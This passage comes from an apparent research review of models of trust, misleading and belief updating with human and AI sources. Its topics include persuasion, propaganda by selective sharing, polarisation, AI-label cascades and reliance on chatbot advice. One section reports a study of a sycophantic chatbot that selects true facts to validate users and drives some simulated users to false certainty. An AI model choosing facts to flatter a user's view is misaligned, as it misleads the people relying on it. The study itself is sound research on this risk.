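The order of the reports matters under the compensatory policy because a report that cancels an opposing belief loses any leftover strength. Order would make no difference under Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods. DL-BT also doesn't represent whether the second colleague checked the change or just repeated what the first one said. The trust grades stay fixed whatever the sources report, so the reviewer can't lose trust in a source she thinks has misled her.

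### When a hearer thinks she has been misled

Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, study events that lower trust. By their definition, a hearer judges an event misleading if the source conveys a statement P, P would normally imply another statement Q given what everyone takes for granted, and Q is false or the source doesn't believe it. P itself can be true and sincere, like the earlier report that the payment code had no flaw. If the reviewer takes that report to mean that the whole change is sound, the report is misleading, and it would be even if the tool hadn't found the flaw in the login code.

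The hearer makes this judgement herself and can get it wrong. When b rejects a's true warning, she thinks what he conveyed is false, so in her view he has misled her. She then has a reason to trust him less next time.

Ismail and Attia classify misleading events by four questions with three possible answers each, and number the 81 resulting kinds from 0 to 80 in order of increasing damage to trust. Whether the source intended harm counts most, followed by whether it intended to deceive, whether it believed P, and whether believing Q was good or bad for the hearer. If b thinks that a was sincere and well-meaning, and that believing him would have hurt her, the event is number 2. If she thinks that he lied to deceive and harm her, it is number 80. An honest speaker therefore loses much more credibility if the hearer attributes their disagreement to a lie rather than a mistake.

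The ranking draws partly on experiments by the psychologists Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer, who found that selfishness and willingness to harm reduce trust, while deception alone doesn't always do so. The evidence doesn't support a strict order of all 81 kinds, though. The order also oddly treats some errors as worse than lies. A source without a mind, such as a sensor, gets the middle answer to the three questions about beliefs and intentions. If its error hurts the hearer, the event is number 41, while a well-meaning person's lie that hurts her is only number 26. A reviewer who saw an AI tool as an instrument would thus lose more trust over its harmful errors than over a kind colleague's harmful lies. Ismail and Attia leave a full theory of how trust declines and recovers as a long-term goal.

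### Reasoning back from a boast

The annals of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser exaggerate his victories but don't invent them. To interpret each claim, the historian Baruch Halpern asks how little the king could have done and still made it. A boast of conquering Egypt, for instance, might rest on a raid on a border post. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) formalise this method in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*. They write s → s′ if a speaker could declare s′ when the true state is s. A listener who hears s′ concludes that the true state is one of those with an arrow to s′.

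These models build on work by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in which speakers can lie only in ways that the listener's published rules suggest to them. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to read any change that touches the payment code. A contractor whose payment change had no second reader can see from the rule which fact to alter, so he claims that there was one. No rule prompts him to lie about touching the payment code, so he reports that truthfully. The reviewer can therefore trust that the change touched the payment code, but not that a second engineer read it. An honest contractor who did have a second reader gives the same report, so the reviewer is just as unsure about him.

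In this framework, a reviewer misjudges a speaker by having the wrong arrows. If she has too many, she treats an honest report as a possible boast and learns too little from it, while having too few may lead her to rule out the true state. Halpern's reading of the biblical story of King David shows how much the arrows can affect a reader's conclusion. He concluded that, of the murders in the books of Samuel, David was probably innocent only of the one the text accuses him of. If the biblical author had simply been honest, the same method would have treated a true defence of David as evidence against him.

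Conradie and colleagues also consider listeners who form their arrows over a long interaction. A speaker can try to give them false ones, as a conjurer does when he lets the audience think they have spotted the trick. Trust then depends on the speaker's apparent motives and strategy as well as on how often he has told the truth. Conradie and colleagues suggest that supervisors could audit AI systems by modelling them as strategic speakers. This is still a proposal, since their two case studies are about a businessman dealing with a banker and about King David. A supervisor who modelled an honest system this way would start with too many arrows and discount its reports.

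### Reasons for disbelief and degrees of belief

These logics distinguish between hearers who think a flaw is equally probable but disbelieve the speaker for different reasons. A model that recorded only those probabilities would treat the hearers as identical. For example, two reviewers may both ignore a developer's warning, one because she thinks he is mistaken and the other because she thinks he is lying. A failed test might convince the first, but the second may suspect that he faked it.

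The logics are much less informative about amounts of evidence and trust. Van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearer rejects the hundredth true warning just as she rejected the first. In the earlier probability model, enough independent reports could convince a reviewer who underrated their reliability, as long as she thought them better than chance. The logical rules also do not account for how often a source has been right. DL-BT has grades of trust but no rule for learning them from experience. Simulations can include degrees of belief and trust. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, simulated speakers who only partly disbelieve what they say, and studied how the damage to a hearer's beliefs depends on the severity of the lies and on her trust in the liar.

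## Simulated hearers: selected truths and trust learned from agreement

A simulation can follow a hearer through hundreds of reports and count how often she ends up wrong. That frequency is hard to work out from equations when her beliefs affect what she hears next or whom she trusts. These simulated hearers are computer programs that follow fixed rules, and in most of the simulations nobody deliberately gives them false evidence.

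### A chatbot that reports only true facts

Some people have become convinced of wild falsehoods after long conversations with AI chatbots. A common explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to validate whatever the user says. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled how this could happen to a user who reasons well. Suppose she wonders whether vaccines are safe, and they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

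1. The user says "safe" or "dangerous", choosing each with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If they are dangerous, each has a 40% chance of pointing to safety and a 60% chance of pointing to danger.
3. The chatbot reports one of the facts. A sycophantic reply gives the fact that best supports what she just said, and an impartial reply gives one at random.
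4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues call this chatbot a factual sycophant, because it selects facts but never says anything false. Their "naive" user thinks every reply is impartial.

Suppose she starts at 50%, says "dangerous" and gets a sycophantic reply. Since vaccines are safe, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts points to danger, in which case the chatbot reports it. She thinks the chatbot chose the fact at random, so she applies a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and raises her probability of danger to 60%. A user who knew about the selection would compare that 64% with the 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) if vaccines were dangerous, which gives a ratio of 1.3 and a probability of 57%. If both facts point to safety, the chatbot has to report one of them. The naive user's probability of danger then falls to 40%, but the informed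 user's would fall to 31% because she would realise that both facts pointed to safety.

The naive user correctly believes that every fact is true, but she is wrong about how the chatbot chose the facts, so she trusts the source's description too much.

The mistake grows because the opinion she states next depends on her new belief. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, she hears a fact pointing to danger 64% of the time when she says "dangerous" and 16% when she says "safe". If her probability that vaccines are safe drops below about 29%, she says "dangerous" so often that the chatbot's replies push her further from the truth on average. The table gives her chance of ever becoming 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous.

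| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chance of false certainty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 100% | 15% |

These are new calculations from the model's settings, with no limit on conversation length. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, so their rates should be somewhat lower. They found a significant increase in false certainty even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. A chatbot that could also invent facts led more users to false certainty, including half of them when every reply was sycophantic.

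Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knew how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gave one. She started out considering every rate equally likely, and learned about the rate and the vaccines together. She reached false certainty much less often, but when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic, she still reached it significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than the one that invented facts, perhaps because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them.

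Her risk is small, though. To go from 50% to 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous, she has to see a conversation at least 99 times as probable if they are dangerous as if they are safe. If they are safe, such conversations therefore happen at most once in 99 times, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The risk can be higher at a particular rate, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users. But the large numbers in the table are all for the naive user, who applies Bayes' rule to the wrong likelihoods.

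The simulation shows that selecting facts can by itself make a user falsely certain, even if every fact she accepts is true and she updates consistently. It can't show how many real users this happens to, because the simulated user has no other source of information and never asks why the facts keep supporting her view.

### Selective sharing of real results

Unlike the factual sycophant, tobacco companies had a view of their own to promote. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how these companies publicised independent research that suited them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this strategy.

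In their model, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Each scientist who favours the new treatment tests it on a number of patients every round. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear directly from some of the scientists and update by Bayes' rule. A propagandist also sends them every study in which the new treatment happened to do worse than the old one. All these studies are real, and the scientists are unbiased.

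For many settings, all the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. A calculation from the model's rules shows how. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients per round. About 26% of the studies will show fewer than five successes, which gives the propagandist about five misleading results a round. A policy maker who counts these results as new evidence must hear directly from 16 scientists for her belief to move towards the truth on average. If she recognises results she has already seen, nine scientists are enough. If each study has 100 patients, she needs to hear from only two.

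Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend a few large studies over many small ones. They also find that adding scientists can make policy makers more likely to be misled if they still listen to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist has more misleading results to pass on.

A policy maker who understood the selection could learn from how many results the propagandist left out. If the new treatment were worse, working 45% of the time, about ten of the 20 studies would show fewer than five successes. Receiving only five such studies is evidence that the treatment is better, with a likelihood ratio of about 15 from the count alone. The simulated policy makers can't make this inference, because their rule treats the propagandist's results like anyone else's. They also can't discount a source, however one-sided it is.

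An honest speaker can do some of the same damage. In another version, the policy makers hear only from a journalist, who tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side every round. They still move towards the truth because the favourable studies are stronger on average, but they often move much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random. Balanced reporting did not lead to better beliefs than random selection in any of the cases that Weatherall and colleagues tried.

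Weatherall and colleagues could remove the propagandist from their model and change nothing else, so they could be sure that the propagandist caused the false beliefs in it. This doesn't prove that the same strategy delayed tobacco regulation. They also rely on historical evidence for that conclusion, and they describe the model as showing what could happen in the real world.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees

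A hearer who wants to protect herself from selective sources has to decide which sources to trust. If she never learns the truth directly, she may judge them by how well their reports fit what she already believes. The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this into a rule, which *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* sets out. The hearer has a belief P that a claim is true and a range of possible values x for the source's reliability, with weights f(x). Her perceived reliability q is the average of x under those weights. When the source says that the claim is true, she makes two changes:

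$$P_{\text{new}}=\frac{qP}{qP+(1-q)(1-P)},\qquad f_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{xP+(1-x)(1-P)}{qP+(1-q)(1-P)}\,f(x)$$

The formula on the left is Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio q/(1 − q). The formula on the right raises the weight she puts on high reliability if she already thought the claim likely, and lowers it if she thought it unlikely.

Each formula is reasonable for a single report, but using them repeatedly can go badly wrong. Suppose the code reviewer gives a flaw a 10% probability. Her weights are f(x) = 2x, a common choice in these simulations, which gives q = 0.67. A developer now correctly reports the flaw four times, each time after a fresh check. The table compares Olsson's rule with a full application of Bayes' rule, in which she considers every combination of the claim and the developer's reliability together. (These are new calculations.)

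| Correct reports of the flaw | Belief under Olsson's rule | Perceived reliability under Olsson's rule | Belief under full Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.67 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.47 | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.41 | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.36 | 36% |

After two reports, the reviewer using Olsson's rule thinks the developer is wrong more often than right, so she treats his further warnings as evidence that the change is sound. Under full Bayesian updating, her belief that the flaw is real keeps rising, because four matching reports are likely if the developer is reliable and the flaw is real. Olsson's rule loses this connection because it stores her belief in the claim and her trust in the developer separately. Her mistake comes from this shortcut, not from treating a surprising report as evidence against its source.

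*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared Olsson's rule with never changing one's trust. In one set of simulations, isolated hearers started with a perceived reliability of 0.66 and received ten reports each. The two kinds of hearer did about equally well, but those who updated their trust ended up with less accurate beliefs when the source was much better than chance. Neither kind did well with a source that was usually wrong. Hearers who updated their trust did slightly better than those who didn't when they also started with accurate prior probabilities.

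The follow-up on timing put 50 hearers in a network with mostly local links and a few that connect distant parts. In each of 50 steps, every hearer had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world. Hearers who were more than 80% sure of their view had a 25% chance of telling their neighbours. Half the simulations fixed perceived reliability at 0.66, and the other half started it at about the same level and updated it with Olsson's rule.

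Among hearers who talked to one another, those who updated their trust were more accurate at first, because they quickly came to trust the sources that agreed with them. Hearers with fixed trust then caught up, and when the evidence was right 66% of the time, they had overtaken the others by the end. Some of the networks whose hearers updated their trust had settled into opposing camps, whose members treated reports from the other side as evidence for their own view. When the evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time, hearers with fixed trust caught up but had no visible lead within the 50 steps.

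Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, ran larger simulations with 30, 60 or 90 hearers and evidence that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Average accuracy was again similar for hearers with fixed trust and hearers who updated their trust, but polarisation differed. They called a network polarised if at least one hearer was more than 99.9% sure of the claim and at least one was less than 0.1% sure. This never happened among hearers who had fixed trust and didn't communicate. Updating trust and communicating each caused some polarisation. Together they could cause more than the sum of their separate effects, and the problem grew with the size of the network.

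Hahn and colleagues paired each hearer with a "shadow" who received the same evidence from the world but nothing from other hearers, so any difference between the two must come from communication. This comparison is much cleaner than any researchers could make on a real social network. But the hearers share only their conclusions and treat each one they receive as independent evidence, even if it repeats something they said themselves. Some of the polarisation may come from this double counting, so the results don't show that people who traced where their neighbours' opinions came from would split in the same way. Experiments are needed to test whether people learn whom to trust by anything like Olsson's rule.

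### Groups that split for good

People can also split into camps when all the evidence is honest and everyone sees it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses the model of scientists and treatments, without a propagandist, and changes only how the scientists weigh evidence. They give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. This differs from the confirmation bias that a single surprising report can produce, because the scientists discount a result based on who ran the study, regardless of whether the result was surprising.

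If two scientists' beliefs are a distance d apart, O'Connor and Weatherall's rule comes down to

$$P_{\text{new}}=P_{\text{old}}+\bigl(1-\min(1,md)\bigr)\,(P_{\text{Bayes}}-P_{\text{old}})$$

where P_Bayes is the belief that the evidence would justify at face value and m measures how quickly distrust grows. With m = 2, a scientist ignores anyone whose belief is 50 or more percentage points from hers.

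For example, two scientists know that the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. One gives the better rate a 60% probability, so he tests the treatment on ten patients. The other gives it 20%, so she doesn't test the treatment. It works for six of his patients, as expected at the better rate, and his belief rises to 77%. If she took this result at face value, her belief would rise from 20% to 36%. Because their beliefs were 40 points apart, she moves only a fifth of the way, to 23%. Their beliefs are now 54 points apart, so she ignores his next result, and every later one unless unlucky results bring his belief back towards hers. If she had given his results full weight, six rounds like the first would have made her 97% sure of the better rate.

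Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulations ended in a permanent split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. They warn against taking these shares seriously, because the shares depend on which settings they chose to include. A single lasting dissenter also counted as a split. The pattern is more informative than the percentages:

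- With no distrust (m = 0), the group always reached agreement, usually on the truth.
- At m = 1, it still reached agreement but took two to three times as long on average.
- Above m = 1, permanent splits were possible. They became more common as m increased, and more scientists ended up with the false belief.

In a version with stronger distrust, scientists treated results from colleagues with very different beliefs as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Splits became slightly more common, and the sceptics became nearly certain of the falsehood instead of staying doubtful.

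A permanent split requires trust to fall to zero at some distance. If distant colleagues keep even a little influence, the group eventually agrees, though perhaps too slowly to matter in practice.

O'Connor and Weatherall were partly trying to explain a dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Each side distrusts the other's data. The simulation shows that such a dispute could last even if all the doctors were honest and wanted the truth, but it doesn't show that this is why the Lyme dispute has lasted. Distrust also has no benefit in the simulation, because every scientist in it is reliable. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a similar model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one scientist is biased, and the group does better if its members can learn to ignore him. For the Lyme dispute, they suggest asking independent researchers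 to review the evidence, because each side's beliefs may be closer to those of the researchers than to those of its opponents.

### One AI label and many users

When a social media platform shows everyone the same AI label on a news story, one user's trust in the AI can affect what other users learn. Lu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), using a standard economic model of information cascades. Users judge one after another whether a story is real or fake. Each user has a private impression that is right with probability h. They also see the AI label and all earlier judgments, but not the impressions behind those judgments.

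If users think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions, the first user follows the label whatever she thinks of the story. The next user therefore learns nothing new from her judgment and follows the label too. The whole crowd ends up agreeing with the AI, and none of their own impressions become public. An outsider who saw 50 matching judgments might mistake them for 50 independent opinions, although they all rest on one label.

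If users think that the AI is less accurate than their own impressions, the first user follows her impression. When it agrees with the label, everyone after her follows the two together. When it disagrees, the second user's impression decides what happens next. If it also disagrees with the label, the crowd settles against the label, and otherwise the process returns to where it began. The chance that the crowd settles on the truth is therefore

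$$\frac{h}{1-h+h^2}\ \text{ if the label is right, and }\ \frac{h^2}{1-h+h^2}\ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

With h = 0.7, these chances are 89% and 62%. The next table applies the formulas to labels of different quality.

| True accuracy of the AI | Crowd accuracy if users think the AI is at least as good as they are | Crowd accuracy if users think it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 77% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% |
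| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that over-trust in a weak AI does harm, while under-trust in a strong one only wastes information. With no label, the crowd would be right about 75% of the time. If users over-trust an AI that is only 55% accurate, having the label lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. If they under-trust an AI that is 95% accurate, they miss out on 8 points but still do better than with no label.

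The table also shows that calibrated trust isn't always best for the crowd. When the AI is 75% accurate, a user who knows this should follow it over her own impression, which is 70% accurate. But the crowd would be right more often if everyone underrated the AI, because some of their impressions would then become public. With h = 0.7, under-trust reduces the crowd's accuracy only when the AI is more than about 84.5% accurate.

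Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn. The AI's labels were right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Perfectly calibrated users would therefore have followed every label. Participants who saw the label after forming an impression instead gave it, on average, about half as much weight as their own impression, though more than three times as much as one earlier participant's judgment. About a fifth of these participants fell into a group that gave the label at least as much weight as their own impressions.

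Showing each user a label from a different AI improved the crowd's accuracy in further simulations, even when users trusted the labels too much. But this result depends on the AIs making their mistakes independently, and systems with similar training may not. The model also treats people's impressions as independent, which the experiment gives some reason to doubt. On certain stories, groups tended to end up disagreeing with the label whether or not it was right, which suggests that the participants shared the same first impression, right or wrong. If impressions overlap like this, a crowd that ignores a weak label has less independent evidence than the table assumes.

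## A reviewer who combines her own evidence with an AI's

In the cascade model, each user who saw an AI label on a news story followed either the label or their own impression. A code reviewer usually combines her own reading of a change with the tool's report on it. She has probably noticed some of the same things the tool did. Because of this overlap, listening to the tool can make her less accurate even if she knows exactly how reliable it is.

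### Evidence as cues

Kong and colleagues treat evidence as a set of cues. In a code change, a cue might be an unvalidated input or a test that covers every branch. Each cue points towards "flawed" or "sound" with some random error, and the errors are independent. The person and the AI each see some of the cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also sees.

The capability τ of the person or the AI is the number of cues they see multiplied by the information in each cue. With an even prior, someone who adds up the log-odds from their own cues and picks the likelier answer is right with probability

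$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\tau/2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A capability of 1 means 76.0% accuracy, and a capability of 0.4 means 67.3%.

The person ends up with two totals, her own log-odds ℓ_H and the AI's ℓ_A, and decides by the sign of w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A. Her weights are

$$w_H=\frac{\tau_H-\alpha\lambda\tau_A}{\tau_H-\alpha^2\lambda^2\tau_A},\qquad w_A=\beta\,\frac{\tau_H(1-\alpha\lambda)}{\tau_H-\alpha^2\lambda^2\tau_A}$$

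Here α is her awareness of the overlap, from 0 to 1, and β is the weight she gives the AI's advice. If α and β are both 1, the weights are those that Bayes' rule requires, and she is at least as accurate as either party alone. If α is 0, she treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, and the weights are 1 and β. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Kong and colleagues cite earlier evidence of it in how people form beliefs and make financial decisions.

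For any weights, the accuracy of the pair is Φ(r), where

$$r=\frac{w_H\tau_H+w_A\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\,(w_H^2\tau_H+w_A^2\tau_A+2w_Hw_A\lambda\tau_A)}}$$

The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice.

### Honest advice that lowers accuracy

Suppose the reviewer sees 25 cues and the tool sees 10, nine of which she has already seen. Each cue carries 0.04 units of information, so her capability is 1, the tool's is 0.4, and λ is 0.9. The tool reports its total honestly, and she gives that total full weight (β = 1), ignoring the overlap.

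Her combined total now counts 16 cues once, nine cues twice and the tool's single new cue once. If the nine shared cues happen to point the wrong way, the others are less likely to outweigh them than before. One new cue is too little to make up for this, and her accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.2%. (The figures for this case, and those in the table below, are new calculations from Kong and colleagues' formulas.)

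Both the harm and the benefit she misses are small. Even with ideal weights, the tool's total would raise her accuracy only to 76.1%. Her accuracy would be slightly higher, at 76.5%, if the tool showed her only its one new cue. More generally, with an even prior and full weight on the AI, ignoring the overlap never makes a person more than about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than she would be alone, whatever the capabilities and the overlap.

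The harm isn't limited to an even prior. Kong and colleagues prove that if a person who ignores the overlap gains nothing from the AI at an even prior, she gains nothing at any other prior. At the reviewer's usual prior of 10%, her accuracy falls from 90.9% to 89.9%, slightly worse than calling every change sound.

A lower weight on the advice reduces the damage. In this example, a reviewer who ignores the overlap does better with the tool than without it if β is below one third. At β = 0.16 she makes the same decisions as a reviewer who corrects for the overlap perfectly, because with an even prior only the ratio of the two weights affects the verdict. The best weight for someone who ignores the overlap is

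$$\beta^*=\frac{\tau_H(1-\lambda)}{\tau_H-\lambda\tau_A}$$

The best weight is below 1 only when the AI is less capable than the person. If they are equally capable, the best weight is 1 unless the overlap is complete, and if the AI is more capable, it is above 1. The formula therefore doesn't give a general reason to distrust AI advice. It is also of little use to the reviewer, because if she knew the overlap she could correct for it directly. It might be more useful to a company that knows its reviewers double-count.

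### Whether the person, the pair or the AI does best

Kong and colleagues' main theorem covers people who ignore the overlap completely. It compares the accuracy of the person, the pair and the AI, and finds two thresholds for the AI's capability:

$$\tau_{\text{low}}=\frac{\beta+2\lambda-2}{\beta}\,\tau_H,\qquad \tau_{\text{high}}=\frac{2\beta-1+\sqrt{(2\beta-1)^2+8\beta\lambda}}{4\beta\lambda}\,\tau_H$$

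Below the lower threshold, the person is most accurate alone, which Kong and colleagues call impairment. Between the thresholds, the pair is most accurate (complementarity), and above the upper threshold, the AI is most accurate alone (automation). Impairment is possible only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2, because otherwise the lower threshold isn't positive.

The table gives the thresholds as the AI's own accuracy, for a person who is right 76.0% of the time. It includes a weight of 0.285, Kong and colleagues' estimate for real workers.

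| Weight β | Overlap λ | Person alone does best if the AI's accuracy is | Pair does best if it is | AI alone does best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Never | Below 86.2% | Above 86.2% |
| 1 | 0.7 | Below 67.3% | 67.3% to 78.8% | Above 78.8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | Below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | Above 76.8% |
| 0.285 | 0.3 | Never | Below 80.4% | Above 80.4% |
| 0.285 | 0.7 | Never | Below 77.4% | Above 77.4% |
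| 0.285 | 0.9 | Below 65.0% | 65.0% to 76.4% | Above 76.4% |

As the overlap grows, the range in which the pair does best shrinks from both ends. Lower trust moves both thresholds down. It protects people from weak AIs that repeat what people already know, but it also wastes more of a strong AI's evidence, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner.

A more capable AI can also make the pair less accurate. At λ = 0.9 and β = 1, the pair's accuracy falls as the AI's capability rises from 0 to about 0.29, then starts to rise. It falls at first because the AI supplies more evidence for the reviewer to double-count. Scaling up the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap in evidence, either. If a more capable AI samples more cues at random from the same pool, the expected share of its cues that the reviewer already knows stays the same.

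With ideal weights, none of these losses would occur. The pair would be at least as accurate as either party alone, and more accurate unless one party's evidence already included all the relevant information in the other's. In this model, honest advice does harm only when the reviewer combines it poorly with her own evidence.

### Doubting the AI and discounting its report

Kong and colleagues treat a low β as a habit of discounting, not as doubt about the AI's ability, and a short calculation shows why such doubt shouldn't change the weight. Suppose a person believes that the AI's capability is some number t, which may be wrong. She then expects its log-odds to follow a normal distribution with variance 2t and a mean of t if the change is flawed or −t if it is sound. When the AI reports ℓ, the log of her likelihood ratio is

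$$\frac{(\ell+t)^2-(\ell-t)^2}{4t}=\ell$$

Her opinion of the AI has cancelled out, so if the AI's evidence is new to her, reported odds of 3 to 1 count as 3 to 1 whether the AI is good or poor.

The calculation applies only to reports that come with odds. The reviewer has to judge the strength of a flag without odds from her estimate q of the tool's reliability, so she is right to give it less weight when q is low. The argument also assumes she believes the odds are calibrated. If she thinks the tool's log-odds are typically twice as large as they should be, she should halve them under Bayes' rule, and her β will be 0.5. A low β in data could therefore reflect either a habit of discounting or a belief that the AI is overconfident, and β alone isn't enough to tell which.

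### A test with chatbot users

To estimate β for real people, Kong and colleagues needed answers from the same people before and after AI advice. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had collected such answers in *ChatBench*. They recruited workers through the online platform Prolific and gave them multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Each correct answer earned a bonus of $0.10. Workers in the "answer-first" group answered a question alone, then discussed it freely with an unnamed chatbot and answered again. The chatbot was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

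In this group, the chatbot helped far more often than it hurt. Workers using it corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Kong and colleagues kept the cases in which the chatbot recommended a definite option, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the chatbot. The two chatbots fell into different regions of the theorem:

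| Chatbot | Pair's accuracy | Chatbot's accuracy alone | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | Chatbot alone |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | No clear difference |

Workers using GPT-4o gave a wrong final answer 89 times when the chatbot had recommended the right one, and a right answer 51 times when it had recommended a wrong one. With Llama, the counts were 66 and 74. Kong and colleagues found no sign that workers treated the two chatbots differently, after accounting for whether the worker and the chatbot were each right. GPT-4o produced the larger gain because it was right more often, and workers did not give its advice more weight for that.

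The estimate of β was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers appeared to give the chatbot's evidence a little over a quarter of its proper weight. This estimate is tentative because it relies on log-odds that no worker saw. Kong and colleagues measured the chatbot's evidence on each question by how often it answered that question correctly in up to 50 attempts. In 62% of cases it was always right or always wrong, so they had to cap its log-odds, and the estimate of β ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on the cap.

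They also assumed that a worker learns as much from a conversation as she would from those log-odds. A worker with β = 1 would then recognise the questions on which the chatbot always fails. Real workers often can't, however much they trust it, so part of the gap between 0.285 and 1 may be due to missing information. The 89 correct recommendations that didn't lead to a correct answer are more direct evidence of under-reliance on GPT-4o, although they don't show how much of it a better-informed worker could have avoided.

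Kong and colleagues simulated a rule to test how much calibrated trust would help when the worker and the chatbot disagreed. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's success rate on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the chatbot's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. Always following GPT-4o would have been slightly more accurate. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers did better because they could read Llama's reasoning and judge the particular answer, which the rule could not do.

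ChatBench provides much less evidence about correlation neglect than about trust. One estimation method gave an awareness of about 0.3 and another gave 1, and the methods disagreed about which chatbot's evidence overlapped more with the workers'. Every estimate of a chatbot's overall overlap was below 0.5. At β = 0.285, honest advice should do harm only if the overlap is above 0.86, which is far higher than any of these estimates.

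The results are also limited to two models from 2024, paired with crowd workers on multiple-choice questions. A more accurate chatbot would fall further into the automation region on the same questions, but an expert reviewing her own team's code has evidence that a crowd worker lacks. Workers also had to get an answer out of the chatbot before they could trust it. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right when given the full text. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and it often failed because the worker had asked a different or incomplete question.

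### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

Llama's users beat the simulated rule even though they weighted the evidence differently, so the general level of trust can't be all that matters. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate that level from the ability to tell good advice from bad. They object to counting every accepted error as over-reliance. Counted that way, the fully trusting code reviewer over-relied on the tool 90 times in 1,000 changes, although her level of trust was exactly right.

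Their measure covers only the cases where the person, deciding alone, disagrees with the AI. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which she then follows the AI. She over-relies if her level is higher than that of an ideal decision maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

Let R be the ideal decision maker's average score, and R₀ the score from always following whichever party is better overall. Let B be the person's actual score. The remaining quantity, R_m, is the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as she does. Then

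$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Suppose a reviewer and a tool disagree about 100 changes. The tool has a 90% chance of being right in 50 of them and a 30% chance in the other 50, and an attentive reviewer could tell the two groups apart. If she always follows the tool, she makes 60 correct decisions on average. If she follows it only in the first group and uses her own judgment in the second, she makes 80.

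The actual reviewer follows the tool 60 times, in 45 of the good cases and 15 of the bad ones, and makes 70 correct decisions. If she still followed it 60 times but chose the cases as well as possible, she would follow it in all the good cases and only 10 bad ones, and make 76 correct decisions. Her reliance loss is therefore 4/20, or 20%, and her discrimination loss is 6/20, or 30%. Persuading her to trust the tool less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

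Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and others had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar accuracy. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved results, and the experimenters suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would, but nearly all their loss came from following it in the wrong cases rather than from following it too often.

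In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, participants who judged each case before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

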